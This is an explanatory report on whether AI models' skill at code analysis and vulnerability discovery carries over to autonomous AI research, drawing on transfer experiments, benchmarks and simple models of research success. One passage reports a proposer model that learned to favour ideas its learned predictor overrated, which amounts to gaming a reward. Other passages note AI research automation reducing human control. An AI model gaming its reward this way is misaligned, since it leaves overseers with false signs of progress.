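# Whether AI Skill in Narrow Technical Work Carries Over to Autonomous Research

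## The question and the terms it needs

Language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have become very good at some kinds of technical work, such as analysing and repairing computer code and finding security flaws in it. The companies that build these models also want them to do research, especially on AI itself, because a model that could do that would help build its own successors. It is unclear whether getting better at this technical work also makes models better at research.

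In one kind of task, a model receives the source code of an operating system and looks for unreported flaws. It has all the material, and a suspected flaw either makes the software misbehave or does not. In another kind, a model receives the results of last month's experiments, a list of twenty possible follow-ups and enough computing time for three, and must decide which three are worth running. No program can check that decision, and even after the three experiments finish, nobody knows what the other seventeen would have shown.

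Models are already good at finding software flaws. The AI company Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). But people still mostly choose which experiments to run. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI systems write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

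Finding flaws is a *narrow capability*, which means skill at one well-defined kind of technical task. Choosing experiments is part of *autonomous research ability*, which means the ability to take a research project from question to sound conclusion with little or no human help.

### Code analysis and vulnerability discovery

Analysing code means working out what a program does in every case, including cases its programmers didn't anticipate. An analyst follows a piece of data from where it enters the program to where it is used, notes the assumptions about it that each part of the code relies on, and checks whether any of them can fail. Some of the resulting flaws are harmless. A flaw that an attacker could use to compromise a system is called a *vulnerability*, and the search for such flaws is called vulnerability discovery. For years this was slow, expensive manual work done by experts.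 According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024. Through most of 2025, AI discoveries were reported in single or double digits, and in February 2026 one model found more than 500 vulnerabilities.

Those counts mix skill with effort. Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with selected companies came with up to $100 million in usage credits. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raises the possibility that earlier models would have found the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. Epoch AI also separates discovery from *exploit development*, which means building a working way to take advantage of a known flaw. The distinction affects what a "cyber score" means, because most of the fifteen or so security benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule)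 that Epoch AI collected measure exploit development. In June 2026, it knew of no benchmark for discovery in source code on which the best models still had clear room to improve.

### The stages of a research project

Research has no such short description. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and sorted the answers into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The table below divides the experimental core of that list more finely to show where software work begins and ends, using one invented project as an example throughout. The last column gives the interviewees' 2024 views on how easily AI could take over each kind of work.

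| Stage | In the invented project | Resembles software work? | Owen's interviewees on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Does the order of training data matter? | No | Harder |
| Forming a hypothesis | Models learn faster if easy examples come first | No | Harder |
| Designing the experiment | Train two small models, one on sorted and one on shuffled data; decide what to hold fixed | Partly | Unclear |
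| Implementing | Write the sorting and training code | Yes | Easier for prototypes, unclear for performance work |
| Debugging | Find out why the sorted run loads one file twice | Yes | Easier |
| Running | Start both runs on a computing cluster and watch for faults | Mostly | Easier for monitoring, unclear for organising large runs |
| Interpreting | Judge whether a 1% gain is real or luck | Partly | Harder |
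| Deciding what to do next | Repeat at a larger size, change the method or give up | No | Unclear for priorities, harder for overall direction |

The software-like stages come in the middle of a research project and often take much of the time. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time on high-level planning but thought it crucial to a project's productivity, so even if a model did the work that fills most of the hours, the project's pace could still depend on people.

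Hunting for flaws involves no real choice of question, because the task supplies it. *How I think about my research process*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes research as beginning with exploration, often before the researcher knows the right question to ask, when the only aim is to gain information. The essay argues that junior researchers get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis.

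Interpretation is harder to classify. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held with company researchers, officials and forecasters. The report divides AI research between research scientists, who generate hypotheses and prioritise ideas, and research engineers, who write the code, watch the runs and fix the bugs. It assigns interpreting unexpected results to the scientists, but when it maps Owen's areas onto the same division, it assigns analysing results to the engineers. Both classifications make sense, because analysis includes software work, such as computing and plotting an average, as well as the separate task of deciding whether the plot counts against the hypothesis.

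Toner and colleagues also divide the work into four levels, from roughly easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the last two. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) still named end-to-end research projects as an obvious gap. Most tests use *bounded research tasks*, which have a fixed goal, a supplied environment and an automatic score. *Open-ended research* also requires choosing the question, the method and the standard of success.

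Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer list, splitting AI research into more than sixty tasks. It is named after O\*NET, the US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. According to *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the technology research institute Envisioning, the list has six headings: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, and it calls them subjective. The list is still useful for checking which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

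A model can also fail at tasks that resemble software work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported figures from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Both kinds of task are engineering, so the distinction between "software" and "judgement" is a reasonable rough guide to where models are strong but a poor way to predict how they will do on any single task.

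### How models learn these skills

Most of the systems in these accounts are *agents*, models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Developers train them partly by *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model tries tasks and the training procedure makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely. RL is easiest to run at scale with a *verifiable reward*, a score that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical proof is valid.

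Implementing and debugging offer many such rewards, but choosing a question offers hardly any. If training concentrates on skills that a program can score, the upper rungs of the ladder depend a good deal on *transfer*, in which training or improvement in one domain improves performance in another. The *transfer ratio* measures the size of this effect as the gain on the untrained domain divided by the gain on the trained one, on comparable scales. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over.

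### Three causal pictures

The UK institute AISI found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI capabilities were improving rapidly in every domain it tested. This joint rise may suggest that gains in one skill are improving the others. It has at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is transfer. Training on vulnerabilities might teach a model to form suspicions, test them and drop the ones that fail, and the model might then do the same with scientific hypotheses.

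Another is a *common cause*, where something such as a larger model or broader training raises both abilities without either affecting the other. Anthropic explains Mythos Preview's cyber skill in roughly this way. It says it did not explicitly train the model for that skill, and attributes it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is a developer's account of its own model, and since those improvements include code, some of the skill may have transferred from ordinary programming to security.

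The remaining possibility is separate growth, in which a developer trains models for security and for research at the same time and from the same budget, but neither programme affects the other's results. This has become cheaper. An employee of a leading AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he was using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. A company that can produce that many can afford a programme for each skill it cares about.

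Release histories cannot tell these apart, as some invented scores make plain:

| Model | Cyber score | Research score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 35 | 16 |
| Third | 50 | 22 |
| Fourth | 65 | 28 |

Each model gains 15 points on cyber and 6 on research. Three different causes could produce this table. The developer may have trained only on security tasks, with two fifths of every gain carrying over to research (0.4 × 15 = 6). Each model may have been larger than the last, with the extra size adding 15 points on one test and 6 on the other. Or a security programme may have added the 15 points and an unconnected research programme the 6. In all three cases the columns correlate perfectly and dividing 6 by 15 gives 0.4, but 0.4 is the transfer ratio only in the first case. In the other two, the true ratio is zero.

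The accounts come apart when the developer changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Here are the scores each predicts for a fifth model, cyber first and research second:

| Account | Cyber training left out, everything else continued | Cyber training continued, everything else stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 65 and 28 | 80 and 34 |
| Common cause | 80 and 34 | 65 and 28 |
| Separate growth | 65 and 34 | 80 and 28 |

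Either experiment would answer the question in this simplified case. Outsiders rarely see such an experiment, because successive commercial models usually differ in size, data and training at the same time. Real models also probably mix the three, so the question becomes how much of each is present.

Some indirect evidence bears on the proportions. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI ability arrives in "crashing waves", abrupt surges on small sets of tasks, or in "rising tides" that lift many tasks together. In more than 17,000 evaluations by workers in the relevant jobs, covering AI performance on over 3,000 text-based tasks, they found little sign of crashing waves. A common cause would produce a rising tide, but so would a developer running many narrow programmes at once. The tasks also come from the whole US economy, of which AI research is a tiny part.

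### Why the answer matters

*AI research and development (R&D) automation* means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building new AI systems. Toner and colleagues describe two dangers in it: people would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to respond to its results. Participants in their workshop disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios are, but most thought them plausible enough to prepare for. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026).

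Forecasters want to know when that automation will be complete. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses a working definition of complete under which the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. Nobody can measure that directly, so forecasters extend the trends they do have. A common one is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI objects that the tasks used to measure it leave out much of what research involves, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion of success. Extending a coding or security trend to research assumes that transfer or a common cause will make research skill grow along with coding or security skill. If they grow separately, the trend can't be used to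 predict when automation will be complete.

The same problem has practical consequences for safety rules. Developers and regulators set *capability thresholds*, predetermined levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic assesses autonomy and cyber skill in separate chapters of its report on Mythos Preview. Security tests are easier to score than whole research projects, so it would be useful if a jump in the cyber score gave early warning that a research threshold was near.

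If cyber skill transfers to research, a rising cyber score would be a warning that research ability is rising too, and holding back security training would slow the growth of both. If a common cause drives both scores, the warning also works, but only for as long as that remains true. A developer that removed security material from its training data could lower the cyber score without lowering research ability. If the two skills grow separately, a model could cross the research threshold with no change in its cyber score.

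## Why skills might carry over, and why they might not

Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than a century, with mostly discouraging results. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained volunteers to estimate the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess, and then tested them on other shapes. The volunteers improved less on these than on the rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements. An element could be a remembered standard ("about as big as that rectangle of 49 square centimetres") or the habit of correcting a known bias.

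Later research distinguishes *near transfer*, between similar tasks, from *far transfer*, between tasks with little in common. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet pooled results from 2,375 children who did exercises meant to improve working memory. The children got somewhat better at other memory tasks, in proportion to how similar the test was to the exercise. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined earlier reviews of memory exercises, video games, music lessons and chess. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average effect on distant abilities was zero, regardless of the programme or the age of the people trained. Some people do excel in several fields, but Sala and colleagues attribute this to higher general ability, which helps a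 person learn everything faster.

Research on human learning is only a loose guide to whether training a model on vulnerabilities would help it do research. If models learned as people do, it would help little. But a cognitive-training study gives people a short course of practice on top of abilities that took years to form, while a developer can adjust a whole model on thousands of kinds of task. AI research also includes programming, so it shares an identical element with vulnerability work, while reading does not include chess. Nobody has a good measure of which tasks are similar *for a model*, and two tasks that look alike to a person may depend on quite different things the model has learned. The human findings therefore can't show how large the effect is in models, or even whether it is larger or smaller than in people. Experiments that train a model on one domain and test it on another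 can measure that. The human research can still help by prompting researchers to ask which elements code work and research have in common.

### Shared sub-skills

One skill that might carry over is forming and testing hypotheses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated the debugging flag causing the crashes, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Debugging this way is a small controlled experiment, and a model that learned the procedure from bugs might well apply it to training data or learning rates.

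Another skill that might carry over is keeping track of a large system. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, work that the supervising engineer thought would take a person four years. Anthropic says this is partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. Research requires a similar skill, because the settings and results of dozens of earlier runs bear on the next one.

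Long projects also require a model to use its tools for hours and recover from its own mistakes. The essay *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a researcher who asks each new model to reproduce one of his old papers, about 500 lines of code. Earlier models needed paragraphs of instructions, but newer ones need only a link and debug in the background while he does other work. They still follow wrong leads, and he had not seen one come up with a simple, neat idea like the paper's.

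Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Models are getting better at choosing the next step, which both narrow technical work and research require, but these results can't show that practice with code is the reason.

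A shared sub-skill may also carry over incompletely. A crash is obvious, but a 1% gain in a trained model may be luck. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed machine-learning experiments. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. A model could be excellent at isolating the cause of a crash and still not be in the habit of checking for chance variation, because debugging seldom requires it.

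### Cheaper experiments and Amdahl's law

Coding skill can speed up research without making the model a better researcher. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists tasks such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, checking for suspicious logic and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up researchers' time and offer clear training rewards. A company can therefore shorten its researchers' feedback loops long before it has a model that does research alone.

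How much this helps depends on the size of the experiment. The five researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that coding time is usually the main constraint on small experiments and computing power the main constraint on large ones. They considered an imaginary company in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still take time to run. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, since some techniques work only at scale.

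The general rule is *Amdahl's law*, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose software work takes up half of a 100-day project and becomes ten times faster. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so it runs 1.8 times as fast. Even if the software work took no time, the project would still need 50 days and run only twice as fast. If software work made up 90% of the project, the same tenfold improvement would cut it to 19 days, making it 5.3 times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on what share of research is software work, and people disagree about that share.

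*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law by treating novelty as the part of the work that can't be sped up. Anthropic has run into a more ordinary limit, human code review, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

Strictly, none of this is transfer, because people still choose the 55-day project's question and judge its result, and the model's own research ability hasn't changed. That ability may improve later, if faster projects produce better models sooner. A company could therefore speed up a great deal while its models stayed poor at research on their own, so its pace may be poor evidence of what its models can do alone.

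### Rewards that research lacks

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of attempts. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of scoring research proposals by carrying them out. It assumes 100 rounds of training, with 32 research situations per round and 8 proposals per situation, or 25,600 proposals in total. Testing each proposal on a small model of 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a current AI chip. Teaching this one skill would therefore take 1,152,000 chip-hours and cost more than $16 million, even with test models far smaller than any commercial one.

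*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that agents have difficulty improving pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, because testing whether a change works at scale is expensive. Delay makes it even harder to judge a choice of research direction, since the outcome may not be known for years.

Developers can still train some research judgement directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known benchmark results. They used those results as a verifiable reward to train a small model to predict which idea in each pair had done better. The model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.

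To avoid testing every proposal, Lin and colleagues had a second language model predict how much each one would help, using records of real experiments, and rewarded the proposing model for high predictions. When the set of records was fixed, training drew the proposing model towards ideas that the predictor overrated, and the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. Lin and colleagues therefore periodically ran some of the top-rated proposals and added the results to the records. On held-out tasks with standard language models, the proposals of their trained 27-billion-parameter model improved the measured loss by 17.1 units on average, compared with 6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Before training, the same model's proposals had worsened the loss by 7.9 units.

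*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes research-like training tasks based on published papers. The tasks use continuous scores, such as how fast a piece of code runs, so a model can earn reward for partial progress. The report also describes how such scoring fails when the reference solution and the checking program contain the same mistake. The checker then rejects every correct answer, and the broken task looks like a very hard one.

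These results weaken the argument from missing rewards, but only for the part of research that comes after choosing a goal. In each case people chose the goal, whether a benchmark score, a lower loss or a faster program, and the model learned to judge ways of reaching it. None of the projects had a score for whether the goal was worth pursuing. The results also make it more plausible that security skill and research judgement grow separately, since a developer that can train research judgement directly doesn't need to get it from security training.

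### Whether judgement is a separate skill

Researchers often call this judgement *research taste*. To test it separately from coding, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the reports, while a fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code. Each of the eight AI research tasks had a limit of 40 hours on a single chip, and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing of the best expert attempt.

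At least one kind of judgement is now at or above expert level, and it has been improving quickly. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn think the trend may be a by-product of general gains, and that developers may not yet be training for it directly. That would be equally consistent with coding skill carrying over to judgement and with a common cause improving both.

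However, their tasks supplied the problem and the score. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. They also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

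Choosing what to work on looks harder for models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is a benchmark that gives models the research literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. The benchmark counts a brilliant idea that nobody pursued as a miss, so it measures agreement with researchers more than quality. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, avoided that problem by having every proposed experiment carried out. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments, of which AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new. The agents were much worse at ranking their own proposals. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick from five, but taking the experiment the agent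 wrote down first did about as well as using its ranking.

Kanke's study used models to judge the quality of the proposals, with no human comparison, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Together with *TasteVal*, though, they suggest that "judgement" covers several abilities. A model can be better than experts at planning the next experiment on a given problem and still be poor at identifying the best of its own five proposals. Evidence that coding practice improved a model's planning would therefore not show that it had improved the model's ability to choose among its proposals.

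### A chain of five stages

Even if skills carry over strongly to some stages of research, the whole project may benefit little. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, all of which a firm must complete to produce anything. The paper links this to the O-ring theory in economics, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

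Suppose a model attempts a research project with five stages and has these chances of success: 0.2 at choosing a worthwhile question, 0.6 each at implementing, debugging and running the experiment, and 0.5 at interpreting the result. If the stages are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.022, or 2.2%.

If training on code raises implementing and debugging to 0.95 each, the chance of success becomes 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 5.4%. The model is then two and a half times as likely to succeed, but it still fails about nineteen projects in twenty. Even if all three middle stages were perfect, the figure would be only 10%. Raising only the first stage, from 0.2 to 0.5, would also give 5.4%, with coding skill unchanged. Supplying the research question doesn't guarantee success either. R&D World reported that two agents given questions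 from unpublished conference papers wrote papers that the original authors rejected, partly for weak experimental design.

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a person checks only the last output of a run of AI steps, so adding a step requires no extra checking and only lowers the odds that the whole run succeeds. Small improvements in AI may therefore change nothing for a while, until the AI is reliable enough for the firm to hand over several steps at once. Their data on existing jobs are consistent with this: AI does neighbouring steps together far more often than chance would produce. So a long period in which better coding has little visible effect on research is weak evidence that it never will.

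### Trials in place of judgement

The five-stage calculation assumes that there is only one attempt and that skill at one stage can't make up for weakness at another. In real research, people can try many times, and skill at one stage can compensate for weakness elsewhere. For example, good coding makes tests quick and easy to run, so someone who can't tell which of twenty ideas is best can test them all.

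Cunningham and Shetty recount that in early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent make about 700 changes to the training code of a small language model over two days, with about five minutes of training for each. Roughly 97% of the changes failed, but the around 20 that the agent kept together cut the time needed to reach a fixed level of performance by about 11%. Anthropic argues more generally that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If that is right, poor taste is a smaller handicap than the chain suggests.

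Retrying makes success much more likely in the worked example. If the attempts are independent and the model always recognises a successful project, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0216)^*n*. That chance is 20% with ten attempts and about 50% with 32. With the better coding rates, 13 attempts are enough to reach 50%. Checking each stage before moving on is more efficient. With three tries at every stage and a perfect check after each try, the project's chance of success rises from 2.2% to 35%. If only the three software stages have such a check, the chance is 8.2%, and more tries at those stages can't raise it above 10%, because the model still gets only one try at the question and one at the interpretation.

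All of this depends on recognising success. Suppose the model repeats the whole project until a check accepts the result, and the check passes every sound project but also some unsound ones. This is how often the final, accepted result is sound:

| Attempts and check | Original rates | Two coding stages at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Up to ten attempts, perfect check | 20% | 43% |
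| Unlimited attempts, check passes 5% of failures | 31% | 53% |
| Unlimited attempts, check passes 20% of failures | 10% | 22% |

In the last two rows, more computing can't help because sound projects are rare. Even a fairly strict check passes more bad results than good ones at the original rates, and the model stops at the first result that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same limit with real programs. They let models retry coding problems until their answers passed a standard set of tests, then applied a much larger hidden set. Weaker models more often passed the first set with wrong programs, and some could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited retries. Those models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on their age. Voting among the answers can't replace a good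 check where success is rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes problems on which 1% or fewer of a model's answers are correct, where the most common answer will usually be wrong.

Retrying works well for finding vulnerabilities because a suspected flaw is often easy to confirm. In research, even a numerical score can mislead. Karpathy's agent counted new random seeds among its helpful changes, but these improve a score by luck. METR (2026), the AI testing organisation where Cunningham and Shetty work, has since measured agents on a similar contest to train a small model faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, careful checking showed that the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

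The remaining weakness is the assumption that attempts are independent. A success rate of 0.2 at choosing questions might mean that the model has one chance in five on every project. It might also mean that the model always succeeds in a fifth of research areas and never in the rest, and then retrying in one of the other areas achieves nothing. Cunningham and Shetty build their model on a version of the second possibility. They compare improvements to apples on a tree, of which agents can reach only the lower fraction λ, while people can reach all of them. If agents work alone, the share left unpicked after an amount of effort *x* is

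λe^(−*rx*) + (1 − λ)

where *r* is the rate at which they find apples. If λ is 0.6, unlimited effort still leaves 40% on the tree. Better coding that only makes trials faster or cheaper lets agents pick more apples for the same money, but it leaves λ where it was. To raise λ, training on code would have to bring within reach the kind of idea that the agents could not have found before by trying more often.

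## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

Several research groups have measured transfer directly. They take a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, test it on many kinds of task, train it further on only one kind, and test it again. The model's size and earlier training stay the same, so any change on the other tasks must come from the new training, not from a common cause that improved both skills or from each skill improving separately. Researchers can't rule out those two explanations from the release history of commercial models.

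Most of these experiments train on mathematics, because its problems are plentiful and a program can check the answers. Others use puzzles, and one uses ordinary software work. None trained a model to find vulnerabilities or tested one on a whole research project. They can still show how much skill tends to transfer and what that depends on.

### From bug fixes to mathematics

The experiment closest to the question is *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), which trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to fix software bugs. The training problems came from records of repairs to public software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem gave the model a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and the model had to reason about the fault and write a fix. The researchers scored the fixes without running the code. A badly formatted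 answer received −1, and any other answer received a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the text of its fix matched the one that the project's programmers had accepted. Training took 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, or about 819,000 attempts in all.

The trained model fixed 41.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from projects excluded from the training data. It generated 500 candidate fixes for each bug and used tests to choose one. It could also write those tests, although it had not been trained to do so. It also improved on five kinds of task outside bug fixing: writing single functions, using software libraries, reasoning about what code does, mathematics, and general language understanding.

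Wei and colleagues tested whether more exposure to software could by itself explain these gains. They trained a second copy of the original model on the same repair records using *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, without rewards. They also mixed in general material to preserve its other skills. On the five outside tasks, this copy did worse on average than the original model.

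Practice at fixing bugs can improve a model's maths, though three of the five tasks outside the training domain are still programming. The model may have carried over a way of working. In the published excerpts, it rechecks an early assumption while fixing a bug, considers several ways to write a function, and splits a maths problem into parts. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called these identical elements. A few excerpts aren't enough to establish how often the model worked this way, or whether doing so explains the gains.

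### Practice and imitation

The same contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation appears when the training domain is maths. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy tried maths problems and earned a reward for each correct final answer. Another copy learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions to the same problems, with the wrong solutions filtered out. These are the scores before and after, in per cent:

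| Test | Before | After RL on maths | After imitation on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The two copies learned similar amounts of maths, but the one that practised improved by 10.9 points at programming, while the one that imitated got worse by 7.8 points. Imitation also cut the score on conversation and instructions by more than half.

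To explain their result, Huan and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and choice of words. Reinforcement learning had changed both much less than imitation had. It mostly shifted logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while imitation shifted many words unrelated to the task. This makes sense, because in reinforcement learning a model practises on its own attempts and the training adjusts what it already does, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's habits. The same pattern held across more than 20 public models trained by other groups, although those models also differ in size, data and design.

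The finding matters for forecasts because developers use both methods, so two companies could spend the same amount on security training and get different effects outside security.

### Working out a transfer ratio

These scores are enough to calculate a transfer ratio. For the copy that practised, the average maths score rose from 27.65 to 53.83, a gain of 26.18 points. The average on the four other reasoning tests (science, programming, planning and medicine) rose from 30.15 to 50.98, a gain of 20.83. The paper prints 60.0 for that last average, but the four scores give 51.0. The ratio is then

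20.83 / 26.18 = 0.80

On this figure, four fifths of the gain carried over, but about two thirds of the gain on the other tests comes from planning, where the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. A third copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, improved by less than 5 points at maths, which can hardly explain why its planning score rose to 69.3%. The original model had probably been failing to answer in the form the planning test required, and almost any training fixed the problem.

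Without the planning test, the average on the other three rises from 36.63 to 46.17, and the ratio drops to 0.36. For the copy that imitated long solutions, the ratio drops from 0.69 to 0.04. Including or excluding the planning test therefore determines whether imitation seems to transfer well or hardly at all.

Using relative gains can distort the result even more. Huan and colleagues use them in their own index, which counts a rise from 10% to 20% as a 100% improvement. For the third copy this gives a ratio of 7.4, which would mean that maths training helped other subjects about seven times as much as it helped maths. The ratio is so large because it is divided by the maths gain, which was small.

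The most believable of these figures is 0.36, which means that ten points gained in maths came with three or four points on other reasoning tests. It is a rough guide to how much skill carries over, because a point on a medical exam and a point on a maths competition don't represent the same amount of skill.

### Which skills gain from outside training

An average also hides large differences in how much training carries over to each skill. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained a separate copy of a model on each of six domains, using 3,000 examples per domain. The domains were maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means predicting a piece of code's output or input without running it. Each copy then took 13 tests covering all six domains. The group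 used the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and found much the same pattern in both.

Maths, programming and science scores rose even when the training came from another domain, but logic, simulation and table scores barely changed unless the model had trained on that domain. Cheng and colleagues think pre-training explains the difference. The pre-training data included a great deal of maths, code and science, and reinforcement learning on almost any domain helped the models use it. The data included far fewer logic grids, so the models had little relevant knowledge that training on other domains could help them use. This is a hypothesis, because nobody varied the pre-training to test it.

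After training on all six domains together, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Three models that other groups had trained on maths or science from the same starting model each scored 1% or less.

Outside training improved scores on short programming exercises, but much less on competition problems and hardly at all on the hardest tests. Cheng and colleagues also trained one copy of the model on maths problems of all levels and another mainly on hard ones. Training mainly on hard problems raised the score on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the score on a set of short programming exercises from 82.3% to 73.1%.

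Simulation is the domain closest to code analysis, since both require working out what a program does from its text. Yet training these models on other domains did little to improve their simulation performance, even when they practiced writing programs, which people would consider a similar task.

If transfer depends on earlier exposure, it should also vary across the stages of research. Models' training data contains vast amounts of code and many reports of finished experiments, but much less about why researchers dropped most of their ideas, because people seldom write that down. Training on another domain would then help with implementing and debugging but do little for choosing a question.

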